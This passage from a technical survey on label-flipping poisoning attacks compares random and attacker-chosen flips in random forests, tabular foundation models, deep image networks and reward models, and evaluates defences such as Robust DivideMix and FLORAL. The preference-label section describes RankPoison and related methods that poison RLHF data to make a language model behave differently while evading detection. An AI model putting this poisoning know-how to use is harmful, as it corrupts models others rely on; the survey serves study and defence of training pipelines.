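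A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, here 100, and normally trains each on a different random sample of the data. Random flips lead different trees to make different mistakes, and the vote cancels many of them. The vote would not cancel the mistakes caused by flips that an attacker concentrates on a group of similar images. Once wrong labels form a clear majority in the group, they are also the majority in most trees' samples of it, and those trees make the same mistake. Because Khan and Abusaqer tested only random flips, their results don't show that a random forest withstands an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

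On full-size datasets, small numbers of unselected label errors have almost no effect on neural networks. Lu and colleagues added mislabeled images amounting to 3% of the training set. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy by 1.52 points for logistic regression, 0.05 points for a simple three-layer network and 0.01 points for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer network by 0.16 points. The test was mild because they added images instead of flipping existing labels, which left all the correct examples in place. They also assigned the MNIST labels by subtracting the digit from 10, which leaves every 5 correctly labeled.

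However, an attack that optimized the added images, with the same 3% budget, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points and the 18-layer network's by 5.54. This experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could do similar damage by choosing only labels.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, by Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), concerns pretrained models that need no retraining for a new task. The user supplies a table of labeled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model uses the context to classify them. An attacker who can edit the context can therefore change the predictions without changing the model. The researchers gave two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 rows of network traffic, half of them malicious, and relabeled some of the malicious rows as benign.

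Flipping up to 10% of the labels in CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network attacks, left both TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL above 99% accuracy. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still reached 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household devices, TabPFN-2.5 reached 99.6% and TabICL 86.9% at the same rate. TabICL's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of six to seven points over five trials. If the percentages refer to the whole context, as they do for another attack in the paper, 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows had the wrong label at 20%, the highest rate tested.

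Nassiri and colleagues do not describe searching for the most damaging rows, and a more selective attacker might need fewer flips. They also include XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, but trained it on the clean labels, so its steady accuracy of 99.8% is not evidence that it tolerates flips better.

### Flips hidden in a rare class

In Dahme's vehicle-sound experiment, relabeling 48 trucks as cars made the network misclassify 95.7% of unseen trucks, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. More flips barely changed the truck misclassification rate, which was 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192. Overall accuracy fell to 87.4% and then 86.4%. The figure of 192 flips can't be right as stated, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks.

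Surprisingly, 48 flips were enough even though about three quarters of the trucks in the training set kept their correct label. Dahme suggests that too few correct examples remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds like, and acknowledges that the small size of the class probably contributed. The experiment was also small. One reported share, 94.87%, corresponds to 37 of 39 trucks, and each budget had only three training runs.

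Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% after the attack. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean network had recognized nearly all of them, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%. Either the network improved on other vehicles by about the same amount, or it was already getting many trucks wrong before the attack. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars, but not how many trucks it classified correctly, so it is unclear how many correct answers the flips turned into errors.

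Per-class accuracy before and after the attack would settle this. Measuring what the attacker gained by concentrating on trucks would also require a run with 48 random flips across all classes.

### Preference labels

DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of answers labeled with a rater's preference. Another common method first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score R, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Reward models usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

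1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is in effect a two-class classifier that decides which answer in each pair is better. Raters can legitimately disagree, so a developer often has no correct answer to check a suspicious label against.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares selected and random flips in this setting. Its attack, RankPoison, tries to make a language model give longer answers, which take more computation to produce, without making the model noticeably less safe. The attacker starts with the pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer and keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, because flipping them should do little harm to safety. The attacker then flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

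The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used that reward model to train LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Result after training | No flips | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
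| Answers that a separate model rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues drew the random flips only from pairs in which the rater had preferred the shorter answer, so every flip rewarded length. Flips drawn from the whole dataset would probably have lengthened the answers less, because some would have rewarded brevity. The table therefore probably understates the attacker's advantage over random flipping.

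Random flips did more damage to safety, however. RankPoison filters out the pairs that matter most for safety, while random flips include them. Without this filter, the model gave longer answers to 82.4% of prompts, but the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7%, more than with random flips. The attacker has to give up some of the intended effect to lower the chance of discovery.

The advantage also depended on the budget and on how the model generated its answers. RankPoison did better than random flips at budgets of 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but not at 1%. In the main test, where the model always chose the most likely next token, the gap was 16 points. When the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the share of longer answers was 70.9% for RankPoison and 59.8% for random flips, a gap of 11 points. The published comparison gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how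 much of the drop is due to chance.

An attacker with a narrower goal can succeed by flipping a much smaller share of the labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who wants the reward model to rank particular outcomes above or below others. In a test on language-model safety, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost every time. Many of the other tests, on simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, required flipping 1% to 10%.

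They compared a gradient-based attack with simpler methods that flip the pairs most similar to the target. Neither approach was always best, but the simple methods were often competitive and sometimes did much better. As with farthest-first against linear SVMs, ranking the examples by a suitable criterion can work as well as an elaborate search. Flipping similar pairs also helps explain why the budget could be small, because 0.3% of all pairs may be a large share of those that resemble the target.

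The attacker may also be the company that runs the training service. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that looks for preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

Flips that depend on the preference pair can lower accuracy even when no attacker chooses them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such flips, called instance-dependent noise, in two preference datasets. Accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers fell fastest for DPO and for SimPO, a related method. It also fell faster on the dataset where preferred and rejected answers differed more. This second result resembles the effect of flipping points far from an SVM's boundary, since reversing a clear preference gives the model a stronger wrong signal than reversing a slight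 one.

In the form of DPO where each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, random flips are a poor substitute for chosen ones when the attacker wants a specific result. The vector is proportional to the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, so random flips push the gradient, on average, along the mean difference. This weakens the effect of the true labels but doesn't steer the model toward any other behavior.

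*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also derives a minimum number of flips for an attacker who needs a particular total shift in the gradient. Each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so a shift of length G requires at least G/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and G = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips, however well he chooses them, and may need many more. In tests based on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the paper's greedy attack did substantially better when the vectors were less alike. The number of flips an attacker needs therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected, as well as how many.

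## Experiments on deep networks trained with random labels

In Lu and colleagues' tests, mislabeled images amounting to 3% of the training set barely changed the neural networks' accuracy. Other researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2020, trained image classifiers on far more random labels. Some found that networks fit every wrong label, and others found that networks stay accurate even when wrong labels far outnumber correct ones. These findings are consistent because a network can memorize wrong labels and still classify most new images correctly.

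### The randomization test

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on two copies of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. One copy had the true labels, and the other had a random label for every image, so a network could fit those labels only by memorizing individual images. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without regularization (the usual measures against overfitting).

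| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

The training error on random labels was between zero and 0.7%, while test accuracy was no better than guessing. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and fitting them took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fit 95.2% of the random labels.

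These networks had at least 24 parameters per CIFAR-10 image, far more than memorization requires. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights. The proof places the inputs along a line so that no two coincide, then gives each input a hidden unit whose output is zero until just before that input and grows from there. The first unit's weight sets the output for the first input, the second unit's weight corrects the output for the second without changing the first, and so on along the line. The experiment also shows that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels, which the proof doesn't establish.

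Zhang and colleagues also tested partial corruption, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. A tenth of these replacements are correct by chance, so p = 50% makes about 45% of the labels wrong. The networks fit the training set perfectly at every value of p, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as p approached one. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) lists test accuracies for a later 34-layer network on the same images: 87.0% at a noise level of 20%, 81.9% at 40%, 74.1% at 60% and 53.8% at 80%. These figures come from Zhang and Sabuncu, who trained the network with ordinary cross-entropy rather than a noise-robust loss.

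Regularization made less difference than many researchers had expected. With true labels, turning off random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, turning off all regularization lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fit 91.2% of the random labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels with weight decay.

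### Why a perfect fit does not determine test error

Suppose an attacker flips a random 20% of the training labels in a two-class problem. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fits every training label, but if neighboring inputs have the same true class, it errs on about 20% of new inputs. A classifier that follows the true rule except in a tiny region around each flipped example also fits every training label, but it almost never errs on new inputs. We can't tell the two classifiers apart by their training accuracy, which is 100% for both.

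*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that real networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels also gave substantially different answers on unseen images. The 34-layer network's error of about 18% at a noise level of 40% lies between the two extremes. The randomization test shows that networks have the capacity to memorize any set of flips, but one has to measure test error to learn how much harm the flips do.

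### A hundred random labels for each true one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the true labels and added randomly labeled examples. Their best networks reached the following test accuracies.

| Dataset | Random labels per true label | Share of all labels that are correct | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
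| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

On MNIST, an average of 11 out of every 101 labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits accounted for 10, so the correct digit was still the most common label. The random labels pull the network toward every class equally. With enough examples, their effects on the weights nearly cancel, and the small excess of correct labels determines what the network learns.

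Networks learn from small batches, however, and within a batch the effects of the random labels cancel only imperfectly. At 100 random labels per true one, a batch of 128 contains on average only 1.3 examples whose labels are guaranteed to be true. Larger batches made a small convolutional network more robust, as this explanation predicts. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as the noise level rose.

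The number of true labels matters as well as their share. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 true labels with 10 random labels per true label, and about 10,000 with 50. Two results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison at nearly the same noise level. Replacing 90% of the labels with random classes leaves 5,000 labels that are certain to be true and 45,000 random ones, for which Liu and colleagues list a best accuracy of 42.7% with an 18-layer network. Rolnick and colleagues kept 50,000 true labels, added 500,000 random ones and reached 85%, though with a 101-layer network. Flipping labels also reduces the number of true ones, so the table above overstates how well a network would withstand an attacker's flips at the same noise level.

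Their method of adding noise might also have made memorization harder. They reused the same images, so one image could appear with many contradictory labels, which no classifier can fit all at once. To check this, they repeated the test on MNIST with a different image for each random label and got essentially the same results. That check used 2,500 true labels, which left enough training images for at most 23 random labels per true label, so it could not cover the ratio of 100 to 1.

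*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the noise is uniform and its rate is below (K − 1)/K for K classes, the same limit as for symmetric losses. This agrees with the experiments. The limit for ten classes is 90%, and 89.1% of the labels were wrong in the most extreme MNIST test.

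### True patterns first, wrong labels later

Random errors do less harm partly because of the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on validation images with true labels peaked before accuracy on the noisy training set became high, then declined as the networks fit the remaining labels. During the decline, small changes to an image altered the predicted class more often, which suggests the boundaries between classes were becoming more complicated.

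They also found that regularization can slow memorization. Dropout worked best. It greatly reduced how well a network fit purely random labels and hardly lowered its accuracy on real data. This qualifies the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks fit most random labels even with dropout.

Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, trained a 34-layer network, and examined the mislabeled examples separately. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of these examples, but later it memorized the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same order at several noise levels, with accuracy on the wrong training labels first falling and then rising to 100%.

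Suppose 40 of 100 similar spam messages have the wrong label "legitimate". With cross-entropy, each message pulls on the network in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. At the start, the network gives "spam" a probability of 50%. The 60 correct labels then pull toward "spam" with a total strength of 60 × 0.5 = 30, and the 40 wrong labels pull the other way with 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the network learns the correct answer. When the probability reaches 60%, the pulls are 60 × 0.4 = 24 and 40 × 0.6 = 24, so they balance on the features that the messages share. But each wrong label still pulls on the features found only in its own message. If there are enough such features, the network can use them to memorize the wrong labels one by one.

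Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur even in a linear classifier trained on two well-separated clusters, if the number of features is slightly below the number of examples. The first phase relies on most of the labels being correct.

### Stopping before memorization

A developer can exploit this order by stopping training before the network memorizes the wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) shows theoretically that after a limited number of steps, a large network's weights are still close to their starting values, and the network fits the correct labels while essentially ignoring the wrong ones. Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, stop at this point, then resume training on only the examples whose labels are almost certainly correct. On datasets with real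 labeling errors, their test error was 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points lower than that of four competing methods.

Liu and colleagues instead keep training but add a term to the loss that holds each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions. With 40% label noise, the added term raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

The developer needs validation data to choose when to stop training. Validation data with randomly flipped labels can still work, for the same reason that Angluin and Laird's learner does. Under uniform noise, a more accurate classifier also agrees with more of the noisy labels on average, so accuracy on the true labels and accuracy on the noisy labels peak at the same time, apart from chance variation. If an attacker chooses which validation labels to flip, the two accuracies can peak at different times.

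Some networks don't benefit from stopping training early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with true labels, plus 1,400 cars randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorized the cars' labels. In larger, deeper networks, it hardly fell, and the best accuracy came after the network had memorized every random label. The result was similar when the randomly labeled images were also cats and dogs.

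They also derive an exact condition for a simpler classifier with a fixed kernel, in data where a share ε of the labels are coin tosses and the rest follow a linear rule. The linear part of the kernel, with strength A, learns the shared rule. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part, with strength B, acts almost like a separate adjustment for each training example, so it can fit a random label with little effect on other inputs. Stopping early helps exactly when

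A/B > 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The threshold is 1.06 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.69 at 20% and 0.19 at 50%, so early stopping helps with more kernels as the share of random labels grows. Even where it helps, the gain can be small. In much of one case that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot, it is a few tenths of a percentage point. They leave open whether deep networks memorize without much harm for the same reason.

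### Memorized errors in language models and pretrained networks

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models trained from scratch. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a wrong answer. For example, 3012 + 2473 might appear with the answer 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 of training, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the sums with wrong answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them and still got almost all new sums right.

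The model still calculated the correct answers to sums for which it had memorized wrong answers. Decoding its second layer on these sums recovered the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Removing information about the mentor from its internal state also impaired its recall of memorized wrong answers, although the model could in principle have stored those answers without identifying the mentor.

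The noise rates in these tests were at most 10%, and Du and colleagues expect accuracy on new examples to collapse at high enough rates. Memorization that leaves other answers intact lets an attacker plant specific errors without noticeably lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

In *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, Gündel and Maier (2019) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and used a collection of 800 chest X-rays to fine-tune it to detect tuberculosis. They measured the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with tuberculosis higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Flipping 30% of the training labels once, before training, lowered this probability from 0.924 to 0.809. When they redrew the flips on every pass through the data, even a 40% flip rate lowered it only to 0.905. A redrawn flip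 usually disappears on the next pass, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorize.

The evidence is weak, however. When half of the labels are flipped once, they contain no information about tuberculosis, so the score should be about 0.5, but the published results imply 0.775. Chance may have had a large effect because there were so few X-rays.

### When the flips form a pattern

Rolnick and colleagues assume that wrong labels come from a random process rather than an adversary. They did test noise that favored particular wrong classes, using MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong class was about as frequent as the correct one.

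An attacker can create such a tie, or a wrong majority, within a small group of examples, as he does on the mailing list described earlier by flipping all 200 labels. For words that indicate spam everywhere, the other 800 messages outweigh the list, so a network may at first classify the list correctly. But for words that distinguish spam from legitimate mail only on the list, all the evidence comes from the 200 flipped labels. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, the network should therefore learn the reversed rule as a shared pattern, without memorizing each message. How soon it does so depends on how distinctive those words are.

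Early stopping will not help if the network learns this reversed rule before training stops. If the validation set contains the same flips, learning the rule will look like an improvement. The loss term of Liu and colleagues could make the problem worse by keeping the network's predictions close to its early wrong ones.

Experiments with random labels don't test such flips. Attacks such as BadLabel, which selects flips to defeat noise-robust training, are a more direct test.

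## Experiments on noise-robust training under attack

The guarantees for noise-robust training don't cover flips chosen by an attacker, so researchers have to attack each method and measure the error. The test is more demanding if the attacker knows the defence and chooses flips to get past it. The results are easier to interpret if the developer gives the method the correct noise rate, because otherwise the wrong rate, rather than the method, may be the cause of a poor result.

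### An SVM that spreads its weights

Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence in the same 2011 paper that introduced their attack. SVM training amounts to finding the weights αᵢ of the training points that minimize

½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ,

where Kᵢⱼ is the kernel's similarity score for points i and j. Each weight must lie between 0 and C, and the weights of the two classes must have equal sums.

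Suppose each label flips independently with probability μ. A flip multiplies yᵢ by −1, so on average the noise multiplies yᵢ by 1 − 2μ. For two different points, it multiplies yᵢyⱼ on average by

(1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ) = 1 − 4σ²,

where σ² = μ(1 − μ). If i and j are the same point, the product is always 1, flipped or not. The defence replaces each product with its average. This multiplies the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix by 1 − 4σ² and leaves the diagonal alone. The factor is 0.64 for μ = 10% and 0.36 for μ = 20%.

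Shrinking only the off-diagonal entries is the same as shrinking the whole matrix and then adding 4σ²Kᵢᵢ to each diagonal entry. This penalizes the weights by an extra 2σ² Σ Kᵢᵢαᵢ². If every Kᵢᵢ is 1, the penalty is 200σ² for a single point with weight 10 and 20σ² for ten points with weight 1. Training therefore spreads the weight over more points, and each flipped label has less influence.

Biggio and colleagues found that the correction helped mainly when C was high, and that it sometimes raised the error. A low C already caps every weight, so the correction has less effect. Spreading the weights also works poorly against flips that all shift the boundary in the same direction, since many small weights can add up to a large shift.

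Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected SVM, so their attacker knew the defence. They report, without giving figures, that the corrected SVM resisted random flips but "still greatly suffers" from ALFA.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports results for the correction with μ set to the true share of flipped labels, under attacks that did not target the correction. On Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the correction raised accuracy from 88.6% to 93.0% when alfa-tilt had flipped 10% of the labels. Against farthest-first flips at the same rate, it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8%. With 25% of the labels flipped, it clearly helped in only one of six tests. Knowing the noise rate was therefore not enough. The correction also assumes that labels flip independently and with equal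 probability, and an attacker's flips violate both assumptions.

### The small-loss rule

Many methods for deep networks rely on networks' tendency to learn common patterns before they memorize wrong labels. If a partly trained network gives a message a 90% probability of being spam, the cross-entropy loss is 0.1 with the label "spam" and 2.3 with the label "legitimate". The small-loss rule is to trust the labels with the smallest losses at this stage of training.

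Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. Each network picks the examples with the smallest losses in a batch for the other to train on, which makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes. The developer chooses what share of examples to keep based on an assumed noise rate. DivideMix also uses two networks, but it separates likely clean examples from likely mislabeled ones by fitting two bell curves to the losses. It keeps the labels in the low-loss group and treats the remaining examples as unlabeled, so the networks still learn from those examples' inputs.

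If a network learns the wrong labels first, as it may on the attacked mailing list, those labels have small losses, so the rule keeps them and discards any remaining correct ones.

### BadLabel

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that has this effect on ordinary image datasets. The attacker trains a network on the true labels and keeps a score for each class of each image, starting at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. After each pass through the data, he lowers each score by 0.1 × (−ln p), where p is the probability the network gives that class, and rescales the scores. A class given a probability of 90% loses 0.01, and one given 1% loses 0.46. After the last pass (the 120th for CIFAR-10), he sorts the images by their lowest score and, starting with the lowest, changes each image's label to its lowest-scoring class until the budget runs out.

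The attack picks images that the network classifies easily and gives them the labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability, much as farthest-first does with two classes. The flipped images lie close together, so the wrong labels form clusters. A network trained on the true labels would have very large losses on these wrong labels, but a network trained on the flipped labels learns the clusters quickly. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the wrong labels had smaller losses than the correct ones after five training passes. Later, the losses of the two groups became nearly indistinguishable.

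Zhang and colleagues tested 11 noise-robust methods. The table gives test accuracy in percent for seven of them, averaged over the last ten passes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | CIFAR-10, BadLabel 20% | CIFAR-10, BadLabel 40% | CIFAR-10, BadLabel 60% | CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | CIFAR-100, BadLabel 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8 | 75.3 | 55.7 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
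| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 79.5 | 55.5 | 13.0 | 54.8 | 25.7 |
| DivideMix | 94.7 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 16.2 | 74.7 | 40.9 |
| ProMix | 96.9 | 94.6 | 44.1 | 21.3 | 80.0 | 37.2 |
| Early-learning regularization | 87.8 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 30.5 | 68.6 | 43.4 |
| Peer Loss | 86.9 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 35.9 |
| T-Revision | 86.6 | 75.7 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| RoG | 74.8 | 85.9 | 64.2 | 35.9 | 60.8 | 58.6 |

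ProMix, a newer method, also selects examples it classifies as clean. Early-learning regularization, from Liu and colleagues, adds a loss term that keeps predictions close to earlier ones. T-Revision corrects the loss with an estimated noise matrix, and RoG fits a simple statistical model of each class to a trained network's internal features.

With 40% uniform label noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix was 30 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. Under BadLabel at the same rate, its lead was two points, and at 60%, Co-teaching and DivideMix were less than half as accurate as ordinary training.

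Some of the damage at 60% may be unavoidable, because an attacker with that budget can give most images in many clusters the same wrong label, whereas uniform noise leaves the correct label the most common one. The results at 20% and 40% are a fairer test of the methods. At 20%, several still beat ordinary training, and ProMix lost less than three points compared with uniform noise.

A wrong noise rate doesn't explain all of these failures, because DivideMix estimates its split from the losses and Peer Loss needs no noise rate. Peer Loss subtracts the loss on a randomly matched input and label, which discourages the network from agreeing with the noisy labels. T-Revision may have failed because it estimated the noise matrix badly, but this is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues did not test loss correction with the true matrix. They also did not test symmetric losses such as MAE. In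 the mailing-list example, correction failed even with the true flip rates.

The attacker in these tests did not know the defences and chose the flips against an ordinary 18-layer network. The flips also worked when the developer used a different design. With a 40-layer DenseNet, DivideMix reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40% uniform noise but 52.4% under BadLabel. An attacker targeting one method could presumably do more damage, even to RoG, which lost only two points on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise.

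The small-loss rule can also fail without an attacker. Islam and colleagues saw Co-teaching and DivideMix fail on benchmarks where the wrong labels came from classifiers that voted on degraded inputs. A dog in a low-contrast photograph, for instance, may look like a black cat. A network can learn the visible pattern in such mistakes.

### Turning the small-loss rule around

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust DivideMix. It begins with a few passes of ordinary training, after which the network already fits many of BadLabel's wrong labels. The defence then changes each label to raise the loss. It writes the label as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and adds λ(−ln p) to each entry, where p is the network's predicted probability for that class and λ is a step size. The class with the largest entry becomes the temporary label, which is used to recalculate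 the loss.

When λ = 0.8, a wrong label to which the network gives a probability of 98% has an entry of 1.02. A class with a probability of 0.1% has a larger entry, 5.5, so it replaces the label and the loss rises from 0.02 to 6.9. A correct label that the network has not yet learned might have a probability of 15%, while every other class has at least 5%. The label's entry is 2.5 and no other exceeds 2.4, so the label stays and the loss remains 1.9. The wrong label, which had the smaller loss before the change, now has the larger one.

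Robust DivideMix uses these losses to choose its first set of trusted labels and trains on that set for one pass. It then returns to ordinary losses and updates the set only if those losses separate clearly into two groups. On CIFAR-10, it reached 91.8%, 86.0% and 73.3% accuracy with 20%, 40% and 60% BadLabel flips, compared with 82.1%, 57.7% and 16.2% for DivideMix. When it did not deliberately worsen the labels, its accuracy with 40% flips was 59.0%.

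In the paper's tables, other methods were more accurate than Robust DivideMix at some rates, although the text states that this defence was the most accurate at every rate. ProMix did better on CIFAR-10 at 20%, and on CIFAR-100 at 40%, RoG reached 58.6% and Robust DivideMix 45.3%. Robust DivideMix was also less accurate than DivideMix under some random noise, reaching 61.0% against 81.6% with 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-10.

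A larger concern is that Zhang and colleagues set λ separately for each BadLabel rate. At 40% on CIFAR-10, λ = 0.8 gave the 86.0% above, but λ = 1.0 gave 73.7%. At 60%, λ = 0.8 gave 50.3% and λ = 1.0 gave 73.3%. Under uniform noise, a λ of 0.2 worked much better than either. A developer who doesn't know how many labels an attacker has flipped, or whether there is an attacker, can't choose λ this way. Zhang and colleagues also used the original BadLabel flips, which were selected without taking the new defence into account.

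### Training against a simulated attacker

The defence that Bal and colleagues propose, FLORAL, exposes an SVM to new flips throughout training. They describe it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The SVM leads, and a simulated attacker follows. Each round has three steps:

1. The simulated attacker ranks the training points by their current weights αᵢ and takes the top B.
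2. He flips the labels of k of these points, picked at random. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. The training program moves the weights one gradient step toward the best fit to these labels, then adjusts them to satisfy the SVM's constraints.

The simulated flips last only one round. They keep the SVM from depending heavily on any single label, and they can undo real flips. A distant point with a flipped label tends to get the maximum weight, so it ranks near the top, and a second flip restores its true label. On Moon, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the labels the real attacker had flipped.

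The table compares final test accuracy in percent with 25% of the labels flipped, averaged over five runs.

| Data and attack | Ordinary SVM | SVM with kernel correction | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, farthest-first | 71.7 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| Moon, ALFA | 75.0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 72.2 | 72.3 | 82.4 |
| Moon, greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues | 82.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
| MNIST 1 and 7, FLORAL's own attack | 74.1 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
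| MNIST 1 and 7, alfa-tilt | 71.3 | 70.1 | 78.8 |

FLORAL was 1 to 10 points more accurate than the ordinary SVM, and it lost only 0.2 points on clean Moon data. But when ALFA flipped 10% of the Moon labels, a label-cleaning method reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for FLORAL.

The benefit was much smaller on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative. Bal and colleagues trained the SVMs on features from RoBERTa, a language model. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa reached 77.2%, an ordinary SVM on its features 85.8%, and FLORAL 86.4%. Almost all of FLORAL's gain over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM on these features rather than from the simulated attacker. It is unclear whether RoBERTa learned the features from clean or flipped labels. Clean labels would have given all the SVMs an advantage over the RoBERTa model they were compared with.

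None of the real attackers adapted to FLORAL, and most of the flips came from attacks on other classifiers. In one MNIST test, the flips came from the same rule that FLORAL trains against, which may favor the defense. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may work less well against other attacks. An adaptive attacker might flip a whole group of similar messages, as on the mailing list. An SVM that can treat the group separately will fit those labels easily, so each message needs only a small weight and FLORAL's simulated attacker will seldom pick it.

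FLORAL also requires a guess, B, at the attacker's budget. On the Moon dataset, a small B worked best with clean labels and a larger one worked best with many flipped labels. The main results use the best setting for each case. Bal and colleagues prove that training settles at an equilibrium with the simulated attacker if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and takes small enough steps, but their proof does not limit the error that a real attacker can cause.

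The amount of computation grows quickly with dataset size. Training on 20,000 reviews took 1,000 rounds, each with up to 1,000 smaller steps to adjust the weights. Every round also uses the similarity scores for all pairs of reviews, a matrix with 400 million entries. For a million messages, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

### Changing how training uses each example

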